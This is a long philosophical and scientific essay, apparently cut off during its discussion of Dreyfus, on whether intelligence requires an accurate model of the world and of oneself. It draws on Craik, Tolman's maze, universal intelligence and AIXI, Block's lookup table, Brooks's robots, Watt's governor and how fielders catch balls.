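# Whether Intelligence Requires an Accurate Model of the World and of Oneself

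## The question and the terms it depends on

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers commonly explain intelligence by an internal model. On this view, an intelligent being acts well because it can first consult a roughly accurate picture of the world and of itself. A driver slows down before a shaded bend because she expects ice there, and a man who knows that he forgets names writes them down. Few dispute that people work this way at least some of the time, but it is much less clear that every intelligent being has to. Intelligence might have some other basis, in animals and machines that already exist or in a mind more capable than any human one. If it did, people might be unable to understand how such a mind works, or might hesitate to call it intelligent.

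### Two early statements of the common view

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the view its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided thinking into three steps. A person translates an outside event into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and then translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the design or noticing that a prediction has come true. Craik pointed out that machines of his day did much the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea at a given place. The machine looks nothing like a tide, but Craik considered it a model because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the thing it imitates in the respects under consideration.

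A model saves work. An engineer who can test bridge designs in thought doesn't need to build several bridges and send a train over each. Craik supposed that nervous systems save work in the same way. An organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. His model therefore covered the organism as well as its surroundings. He offered this as a hypothesis and allowed that a mind may also work in other ways.

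Evidence from animals followed within a few years. At the time, many psychologists explained animal learning as a collection of habits, each linking a stimulus to a response. In 1946 the American psychologist Edward Tolman and two co-workers taught rats to cross a table and follow a long runway with several right-angled turns to some food. They then blocked the runway and added 18 new paths fanning out from the table. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that 19 of the 53 rats that settled on a path (36 per cent) took the one that led almost straight to where the food had been, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just a series of turns, and he made the result famous in a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men".

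The experiment has replicated poorly. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies that used the maze, including Tolman's. The animals or people tested preferred the shortcut at a rate above chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. More often they favoured a path next to the blocked runway (32 per cent) or showed no preference (26 per cent). Critics had long suspected that the lamp Tolman's team put behind the food guided the rats, but when later experimenters moved the lamp, rats did not follow it. Duvelle and Grieves found no single flaw that explains why later results differed from Tolman's. They conclude that both rats and people in this maze mostly rely on a mixture of learned routines, responses to cues and biases that the apparatus creates.

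Human volunteers who had explored a virtual version of the maze could afterwards draw a reasonably accurate plan of it, whether or not they had taken the shortcut. A creature can evidently have a map without using it to navigate, so a missed shortcut is weak evidence that the map is missing. Duvelle and Grieves object only to using this maze as proof of the wider theory of cognitive maps. They do not dispute the theory itself, since it rests on other behavioural and neural findings.

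### Four separate claims

The common view runs together four claims, which need separate arguments.

1. Every intelligent system has a world model: something in it from which one can predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.
2. The model must be accurate.
3. The model must include the system itself.
4. A mind without such a model would be ineffable to humans, that is, impossible for them to express or grasp in principle, as opposed to merely long, difficult or not yet understood.

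Any of these claims can be false while others are true. If every intelligent system has a world model but many of those models are badly wrong, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. A model can also be accurate about the world but contain nothing about the system that uses it. A weather-forecasting program, for example, predicts storms well but holds no information about the computer that runs it. Claim 4 differs from the others because it concerns what would follow if a mind lacked a model. If claim 1 is true, there are no such minds, and claim 4 applies to nothing. Even if claim 1 is false, claim 4 requires a separate argument, because lacking a model does not by itself make a system impossible to understand. A vending machine has no model of the world, and any mechanic can explain how it works.

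The first three claims are also claims of necessity, which affects what counts as evidence. Finding a world model in every intelligent creature examined so far would show that models are a common way to be intelligent, roughly as Craik proposed, but not that they are the only way. One clear case of intelligence without a model would refute claim 1, though people may disagree about whether a case is clear because they require different things of intelligence. The working definition here is success at many different goals in many different circumstances.

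### Models and policies: the example of a robot courier

An invented example helps define the terms. A robot courier delivers parcels in a town with 20 junctions. At each junction it has 5 possible moves: north, south, east, west and wait. Some moves fail at random because a barrier sticks or a wheel slips, and the courier then stays where it is. It always knows which junction it is at and can reach any junction from any other. The chances of failure do not change over time.

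For each junction and each move, a full model of this town gives the probability of ending up at each of the 20 junctions. That makes 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, which can be arranged in a table of 100 rows of 20 numbers. The row for "north from junction 7" might hold 0.9 for junction 12, 0.1 for junction 7 itself and zero for the other 18. Each row must add up to 1, so any 19 of its numbers determine the twentieth. Most entries in the table are zero because no single move takes the courier across town.

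A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation and, where goals vary, for each goal. If the courier only delivers to the hospital, its policy needs 20 entries, one move per junction. If it must be able to deliver to any of the 20 junctions, a simple policy needs 20 × 20 = 400 entries, all of them moves rather than probabilities. Engineers call a learning method model-free when it learns a policy, or learns how good each move is, without learning to predict what happens next.

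Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term "world model" in several ways. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term lacks a precise definition, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also describes it as loosely defined. There is more agreement that a world model can omit irrelevant details, as a courier's model can omit the colour of the houses. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, requires a model to capture only those aspects of experience that suffice for useful prediction and control, and Zhu likewise asks only for the properties relevant to a purpose.

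The main disagreement is over whether a model has to predict. A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else and guides the system's behaviour by doing so. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network, a program with many adjustable connections, turns camera images into motor commands. The paper says the network has a world model if one can split its computation into two stages, where the first maps the image to the robot's state on a simplified floor plan and the second maps that state to motor commands. It adds conditions to rule out cases in which the floor plan comes trivially from the data or the task.

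Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask for something else. A representation of the present state is not enough for them. Their world model is an approximation to the whole table of transition probabilities, with a limit on its error. If P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the estimate, then

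|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

for every entry, where ε is the largest error allowed. A memory cell in the courier that holds "junction 7" is a representation. The courier has a world model in the sense of claim 1 only if it also contains, in some form, what each move from junction 7 is likely to do. The stricter sense suits the four claims better, because the common view credits models with foresight, and a record of the present offers none.

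Such a table already contains a little information about the courier. If "north from junction 7" fails one time in ten because the courier's wheel slips, the 0.1 describes the courier as much as the street. A self-model is the information a system has about its own body, abilities, dispositions, reasoning or place in the world. Claim 3 is therefore easy to satisfy if it requires only knowledge of the results of one's own movements, and much harder if it requires knowledge of how one reasons.

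A system can also have a model in three ways. The model is explicit if the system stores it and consults it as one, as the courier would if it kept the 2,000 numbers in a file and planned routes from them. It is implicit if someone can recover it from the system's behaviour or internal states, although nobody built any part to be a model. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world, and the courier's list of moves does reflect which streets are reliable. An as-if model consists of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the system, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. Someone who watches the courier avoid a bridge may say that it "thinks" the bridge is unsafe, and that description may fit everything the courier does without describing any of its parts.

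Tolman's maps may have been closer to this as-if kind than later readers assumed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they were a metaphor for, and sometimes an actual diagram of, the causes of behaviour that a psychologist can chart, and that Tolman never meant that the rat had something like a map inside it. Part of Delmore's evidence is that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career and kept describing his theoretical concepts as aids to his own thinking. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who revived the term in 1978 and did mean a map in the brain, drew the same contrast between Tolman's maps and their own.

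The strength of claim 1 depends on which kind of model it requires. If it requires an explicit model, a single capable model-free system refutes it. If an as-if model is enough, the claim rules out almost nothing, since an observer can describe even a mousetrap as believing that whatever touches it is a mouse. The serious dispute is about implicit models, for which one can ask how much of the 2,000-number table a system's behaviour or internal states contain.

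### Three meanings of accuracy

Accuracy is how closely a model's predictions or claims match the facts, and it only makes sense over a stated range of questions. Craik pointed out that any working model is an analogy and, because it differs from its original, "is bound somewhere to break down". So if claim 2 required a model with no errors anywhere, no system could meet it. Even over a fixed range, people use "accuracy" to mean at least three things.

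People who say intelligence requires an accurate model may mean that it requires true beliefs. Suppose a courier expects a lift bridge to fail on one crossing in ten and attributes the failures to the wind, when the real cause is a worn hinge. Its belief about the cause is false, but its prediction stays correct until somebody mends the hinge. A courier with the right explanation would then have reason to revise its prediction, but this one would not.

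The inequality above tests whether predictions are correct, which is a separate standard. If ε is 0.05, an estimate of 0.86 for a true probability of 0.9 passes, regardless of the explanation behind it.

Or they may mean that the model is right about what matters for a purpose. If the bridge route succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the market route 60 per cent, a courier that estimates 70 and 50 per cent is wrong about both but still picks the better route every time. Conversely, a courier whose model has 99 of its 100 rows exactly right can fail every delivery to the hospital if the remaining row concerns the only street that leads there.

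Confusion between such standards is a practical problem in AI research. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint surveying over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges it by whether it improves performance on a task. Both can report progress even though their results cannot be compared.

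Claim 2 is a substantial philosophical thesis if accuracy means having mostly true beliefs. But if accuracy means being right about whatever matters for success, the claim risks being true by definition, because we can always infer from a system's success that it must have been right about the things that mattered. To be worth testing, the claim needs a standard of accuracy that we can apply without first looking at how well the system does.

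### What another basis could be

Six candidates recur in the debate:

- Stored responses: the system looks up what to do in a table that somebody or something filled in beforehand, as a courier with 400 stored moves would.
- Reactive skill: the system ties its senses closely to its movements and corrects itself from moment to moment, in line with the proposal of the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model.
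- Useful falsehoods: the system has a world model, and the model's errors lead it to act better than the truth would.
- A patchwork of local rules: the system relies on many small rules, each good enough in its own neighbourhood, that do not fit together into one consistent picture.
- A different logic: the system draws conclusions by rules of inference that humans do not accept.
- An accurate model in concepts humans lack: the system predicts the world correctly but divides it up in ways for which people have no words and perhaps no capacity.

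Stored responses and reactive skill are possible counterexamples to claim 1, provided they don't turn out to involve an implicit model. Useful falsehoods and patchworks are compatible with having some sort of model, but they challenge claim 2. Patchworks are not unusual if Duvelle and Grieves are right about how rats and people find their way through Tolman's maze. A different logic might count against claim 2 if its conclusions are false, or in favour of claim 4 if they are only strange.

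A mind that models the world accurately in alien concepts is not a counterexample to claim 2, although people often imagine a superior intelligence this way. Suppose nothing in a courier's internal workings corresponded to a junction or a street, and they contained only quantities that no human has ever defined, but one could still compute all 2,000 transition probabilities correctly from those quantities. That courier would have an accurate world model by the standard of correct predictions. People might never be able to understand its concepts, in which case a mind could be both accurate and ineffable.

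## What has to be true of a system for it to count as intelligent

The definition of "intelligent" partly determines whether any of these six candidates counts against claim 1. Some definitions require beliefs, understanding or a model of some kind, so they exclude a system with no model regardless of any experiment. Others consider only what a system achieves. A system without a model might then qualify, and researchers would have to find out whether one can exist.

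### Definitions that count only results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which they treat purely as a policy. For any history of actions and perceptions, it gives the next action.
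- μ is an environment. For any history, it gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A reward is a number that signals how well the agent is doing, so an environment that rewards checkmate sets chess as the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only consider environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
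- Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks how 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but people don't consider that answer intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

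The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward following each action in each situation. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the highest average reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It is model-free because it only estimates rewards. Deep Blue can work out the position that results from any move, so it has an accurate model of chess. The simple learner still gets the higher score because it can exploit regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

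A world model is therefore irrelevant to whether an agent counts as intelligent under this definition. Agents might need one to score very highly, but that would have to be discovered by studying agents, since it does not follow from the definition.

The definition doesn't require accuracy either. Legg and Hutter point out that a wrong hypothesis can be the best one for an agent if the parts of the environment it misses don't affect reward. They also describe a game in which a questioner points to one banknote after another and hands each over if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. The intelligent player made a false prediction, but he chose the action that his evidence supported. Legg and Hutter conclude that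 a measure of intelligence should reward such choices on average, even though they sometimes end badly.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had earlier described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It starts with every computable environment ν and gives each a weight w(ν), for instance 2^(−K(ν)), so that simpler worlds begin as more probable. Its overall prediction is the weighted average

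ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e | a)

where a is a sequence of actions, e is a sequence of observations and rewards, and ν(e | a) is the probability of e in environment ν if the agent does a. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that made them likely. At every turn it considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for the same reason, it is hard to turn the formula for Υ into a practical test. Because AIXI is not computable, it also does not appear in any of the worlds it considers, which are all computable.

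AIXI contains an explicit world model on the largest possible scale, but its score depends only on its actions. An infinite table that listed the action AIXI would take after every possible history would score exactly as high. Modelling the world is therefore one way to get the top score, but AIXI does not show that it is necessary.

According to Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own actions will bring, but generally not what would have followed from actions it doesn't take. Even learning to predict its own rewards can take a long time, because convergence to the true environment can be slow, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) concedes.

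An agent's errors about actions it never tries can last for ever. Leike and Hutter prove this with a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that favours a world in which any departure from some routine means zero reward from then on. Suppose the prior gives this world a probability of about 91 per cent. As long as the agent follows the routine, this world produces the same observations as the alternatives, so the probability never changes. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a departure has an expected value of at most 0.09, so the agent keeps to the routine whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. A courier with such a prior about the market street would take the long way round for ever. It could predict the outcome of every delivery correctly and never discover that the market street is safe.

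The choice of starting weights also undermines the score itself. Leike and Hutter show that, without some restriction on the choice, suitable weights can put AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, had expected that switching from one simple reference computer to another, which changes the weights, would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Because of their result, Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

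Even with ordinary weights, a high total score across possible worlds does not guarantee success in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car AIXI was driving.

### Definitions that consider how a system succeeds

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it becomes good at unfamiliar tasks with less practice and less built-in knowledge. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chollet thought that AI researchers wavered between two ideas of intelligence: success at specific tasks and flexibility across tasks. Programmers can make a machine succeed at specific tasks without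 making it flexible. For example, Legg and Hutter describe a computer that combines separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ score but be next to useless for anything else.

Chollet's definition doesn't mention a world model, but it favours systems that have one. If workers close a street in the courier's town, a courier with the full table of transition probabilities can change a few rows and replan its routes to all 20 junctions. A courier with 400 stored moves may have to relearn many of them by trial and error. A model-free system that somehow learned as quickly would be just as intelligent by Chollet's standard, so the definition at most implies a model.

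Some philosophers also require understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. He argued that such a system can seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding either improves performance, in which case their measure already includes it, or has no measurable effect, in which case it doesn't matter in practice. On Searle's view, this reply misses the point, because he denies that performance settles whether a system understands.

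A related view is that an intelligent being must act for reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella for a reason believes that it may rain and that the umbrella will keep her dry. The second belief is a prediction about the effect of her own action, and a world model supplies such predictions. If intelligence requires such reasons, claim 1 is true by definition. But it may be true only in a weak sense if beliefs are states that an interpreter attributes to a creature.

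### Block's lookup table

The best-known test case for these definitions is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He set aside the problem that judges may be gullible or prejudiced, and took the test to express the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

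Block asks us to imagine every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because people can type only so many characters in that time. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps as the replies that Block's "Aunt Bertha" would give, and stores them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up. Block's argument then runs as follows:

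1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, every system with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored replies could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not just that capacity. It also depends on how a system produces its responses.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Block supports the third premise with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant until people learn his method. Block thinks the lookup machine likewise only seems intelligent, and in fact has "the intelligence of a toaster".

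Block extends the argument beyond conversation. He suggests that an intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures can arrive in a given time, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of them along with a suitable movement. The resulting robot would behave like a person in every situation, but only by looking up its movements in the list.

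The table would be enormous. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version, a tree that stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still ends in (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches.

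### Replies to Block

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that nobody could ever build the machine. Block answers that this does not matter if intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, because even a machine that could exist only under other laws of physics would then have to count as intelligent. The size of the table matters more for claim 1. The machine is relevant if that claim covers every conceivable intelligence, but a table with 10^750 branches is not a counterexample if the claim covers only beings that could exist in this universe.

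The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could exclude the table by requiring sensible replies from a process whose need for computing resources doesn't explode as the conversation grows. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He also doubted that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer might imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body, using the same equations whether it ran for an hour or a decade. Block thinks this machine arguably wouldn't be intelligent either, although he admits he hasn't made the full case. If he is right, an extremely accurate model of something is not enough for intelligence.

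Legg and Hutter mention another amendment, from the computer scientist David Dowe, that would require a machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. This directly excludes the lookup table. It also nearly makes having a model part of the definition, because a short description that produces sensible replies about tides or bridges must capture much of how tides and bridges behave.

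Another possible reply is that the conversation does show intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the table. Block partly agrees, because if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he says a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even if a human designed it. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, though, since Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He says it is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort.

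The difference between the two cases matters for claim 1. Programmers who wrote sensible answers about the world would have drawn on their own models of it, so the machine's success would still depend on a model, though not one the machine used. An accidental table's success would not depend on anyone's model in this way.

One can also reject premise 3 and call the machine intelligent. Legg and Hutter take this position on any agent with a very high Υ. They "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers, so long as it solves a huge range of problems. A table for conversation alone might score poorly, as Deep Blue does, but the robot version would do at least as well as a person in human surroundings. The robot version also meets the working definition of intelligence as success at many goals in many circumstances. It does badly by Chollet's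 standard, because it could imitate a pupil who learns a new game during the hour only if its makers had stored the entire lesson in advance.

This dispute is partly about words, because Block and his opponents agree on what the machine would do and how, but disagree about whether to call that thought. Block doesn't claim that thought requires a world model. He allows that Martians might think by processes very different from ours, and says only that the machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

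It is also unclear whether the table lacks a model. If asked what happens to a glass that falls on a stone floor, it would return the right answer. An investigator could work out much of how the world behaves from enough such answers, so the table contains at least an implicit model. The table is therefore a counterexample to claim 1 only if the claim requires an explicit model and the table counts as intelligent.

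### Unfamiliar patterns of ability

The imaginary machines behave like people and differ only on the inside. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more interested in systems that differ in what they can do. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as having that capacity over a broad range of goals and environments. Under this definition, a system needs information, but not necessarily in the form of a model. They distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles that of humans in behaviour, inner workings or both, from "strange intelligence", which combines abilities and failings in ways that people don't expect.

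Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against ranking minds on a single scale. A researcher could divide all tasks into types, weight each type and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different number. Leike and Hutter's result about starting weights is a mathematical version of the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to become far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, without passing through a stage at which they resemble humans overall.

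Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no change but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics have taken such mistakes as evidence that the programs never learned the concepts they seemed to use. In reply, they cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that found that the programs respond consistently to image features people cannot see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

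For claim 2, this means that a single bizarre error or a single high test score is only weak evidence of how good a system's world model is. But a system that fails at a wide range of goals is less generally intelligent by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, however strange or consistent its reasons for failing.

### Reasoning without a world model

Some AI researchers hold that genuine reasoning requires a world model, because a reasoner must simulate what would happen if things were different. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) rejects this requirement and defines reasoning as a search from a starting point to a conclusion through intermediate steps, where the results so far determine the next step and when to stop. Under this definition, Block's machine does not reason, because it only retrieves a stored sentence when it replies.

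Nwadike and colleagues argue that requiring a world model "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". A person can know a great deal about a city but be unable to plan a route through it, and a program can solve a logic puzzle about a city that doesn't exist. They point out that mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without learning anything from sensors or movement. They grant that world models are often critical for robust performance in physical settings.

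The distinction is sound, but the argument shows at most that a system can reason without a model of the physical world, not that it could pursue many different goals in that world without one. To search for the solution of a sliding-tile puzzle, a program needs to know what arrangement each move produces. If the puzzle counts as the program's surroundings, that knowledge is a small and perfectly accurate world model. In a logical proof, the steps change only what the reasoner has written down, and it is less natural to speak of surroundings at all.

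## Skilled behaviour without a model of the world

In many everyday tasks, the object stays in view, so looking can replace predicting. The best case against claim 1 starts from the skills used in such tasks and also draws on model-free learning.

### Brooks's robots

Mobile robots of the 1970s and early 1980s typically worked in stages. One program turned camera images into a description of the room, another used the description to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could fail. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left out the description and built controllers from layers that each linked sensors to motors and ran all the time. The lowest layer of his robot Allen steered it away from anything its sonar detected. A second layer sent it in a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and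 a third headed for distant open places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robot still avoided obstacles if the higher layers broke down.

Brooks's group later built Herbert, which collected drink cans from people's offices. One layer drove the robot until a can was in front of it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. A person could therefore put a can straight into the hand, and Herbert would carry it off like any other. No part of the robot recorded which step came next, because the state of the world triggered each step.

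In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks concluded that representation is the wrong unit for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". He argued partly from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move and survive, but only a small fraction of that time to get from apes to engineers. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place. According to a later retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he also thought researchers understood human intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right pieces. He wanted to build complete but simple creatures first.

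The evolutionary argument suggests that perception and movement are hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that reasoning can work without a model. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991) that creatures without concepts can do a surprising amount, but that some kinds of learning and control require concepts and others become much easier with them.

A robot from Brooks's own laboratory supports Kirsh's argument. Around 1990 Maja Matarić built Toto, a layered robot that could return to places it had already visited. It did this by building a map. As Toto followed the walls, it stored each stretch of wall or corridor as a landmark with links to its neighbours. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot there. The map was distributed across many small processes, but it could still be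 used to predict which landmark came next.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a much older machine to make a related point about minds. In 1788 James Watt fitted a governor to his steam engine to keep its speed steady when the load or the steam pressure changed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

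Van Gelder's 1995 article "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" compares the governor with a program for the same job. The program would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again. The governor has no such steps, because its arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder (1998), in "The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science", summed up his view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis, though he did not claim that the governor itself thinks.

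Philosophers disagree about whether the arms represent the engine's speed. Once the arms have settled at an angle θ from the spindle,

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), l is the length of the arms and Ω is the rate at which the spindle turns, in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is 48 degrees at 7 radians per second and 59 degrees at 8, so anyone who knows the formula can work out the speed from the angle. Van Gelder replied that mere correlation is not representation. He added that even the correlation breaks down when the governor matters most, because the arms take time to move after the speed changes. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) reports the answer of another philosopher, William Bechtel, that one thing can represent another while the two are still influencing each other.

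Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) also find a representation in the governor, and argue in *When does a control system compute?* that every control system does some computing. On their theory, computing requires something that uses the representation. They say that in a control system the machine under control does this, but only as a stand-in for the engineer who designed it. So the governor's representation depends on its designer, much as the sensible replies in Block's table depended on his programmers.

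This dispute matters less for claim 1 than it seems to. Even if the arm angle represents the present speed, it contains no prediction, and neither does the courier's memory cell that holds "junction 7". The governor's design does reflect one fact about engines, that more steam makes them go faster, so an observer might call the whole device a model of the engine. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts this description but distinguishes between being a model from an observer's point of view and having a model that the system uses. It suggests that having a model may be connected with abilities such as imagination and thinking about what might have happened, which nobody attributes to a governor. But the governor has only one goal in one kind of surroundings, so it is not a clear case of intelligence without a model.

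### How a fielder catches a ball

People can form models, but they don't always need them. A fielder can catch a cricket ball without using its speed, direction and spin, or the wind, to predict where it will land. If the ball is already high, she can fix her eyes on it, start running and adjust her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays the same. At 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres above eye level is 20 metres away along the ground, and when it has dropped to 10 metres it is 10 metres away. The distance reaches zero when the height does, so the ball comes to her.

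While the ball is still rising, her gaze has to rise too. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how, for a ball that flies straight towards the fielder without air resistance. If the ball's horizontal speed is u, a person standing where it will land sees it after t seconds at an angle θ above the horizontal such that

tan θ = gt / 2u

The tangent of the angle therefore grows at a constant rate. Suppose the ball has a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and an initial upward speed of 20, so it lands 61 metres away. For a fielder standing where it lands, the tangent is 0.33, 0.65 and 0.98 after one, two and three seconds. For one standing 10 metres too close, it is 0.42, 0.96 and 2.57, so the rise speeds up. For one standing 10 metres too far back, it is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.61, so the rise slows down. All the fielder has to do is run backwards when the rise speeds up and forwards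 when it slows down.

The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested this in 1996 by filming skilled fielders as they caught balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising steadily. They reached the landing place at the same moment as the ball, whereas someone who had predicted where it would land might have gone there and waited.

The fielder's rule is a policy because it specifies a movement for each change in what she sees, without predicting the ball's path. She may not represent the rule at all. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* discusses a similar rule for cycling, which is to make the curvature of one's path proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of one's speed. A cyclist may represent this rule and follow it unconsciously, or her movements may only fit it, as a falling stone's motion fits the laws of physics.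 Either way, she wouldn't need a model of what happens next.

However, a system that predicts can produce the same behaviour. In "Catching heuristics are optimal control policies" (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues used a model of the ball's flight to calculate the best strategy for a simulated catcher. When the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best strategy looked just like the fielder's simple rule. Prediction became more useful when the catcher reacted slowly relative to the time available. Films of fielders therefore show that catching doesn't require a forecast, but fielders may still sometimes make one.

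### Dreyfus and the radical enactivists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that most skill works without a model. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart wrote that a learner driver begins with rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but with experience stops applying them and responds to the whole situation. They denied that an expert follows the same rules faster or unconsciously. To test this, they had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers spoken at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker player. The test suggests that strong chess does not require deliberate calculation, but Kaplan could still have used an implicit model of the game.

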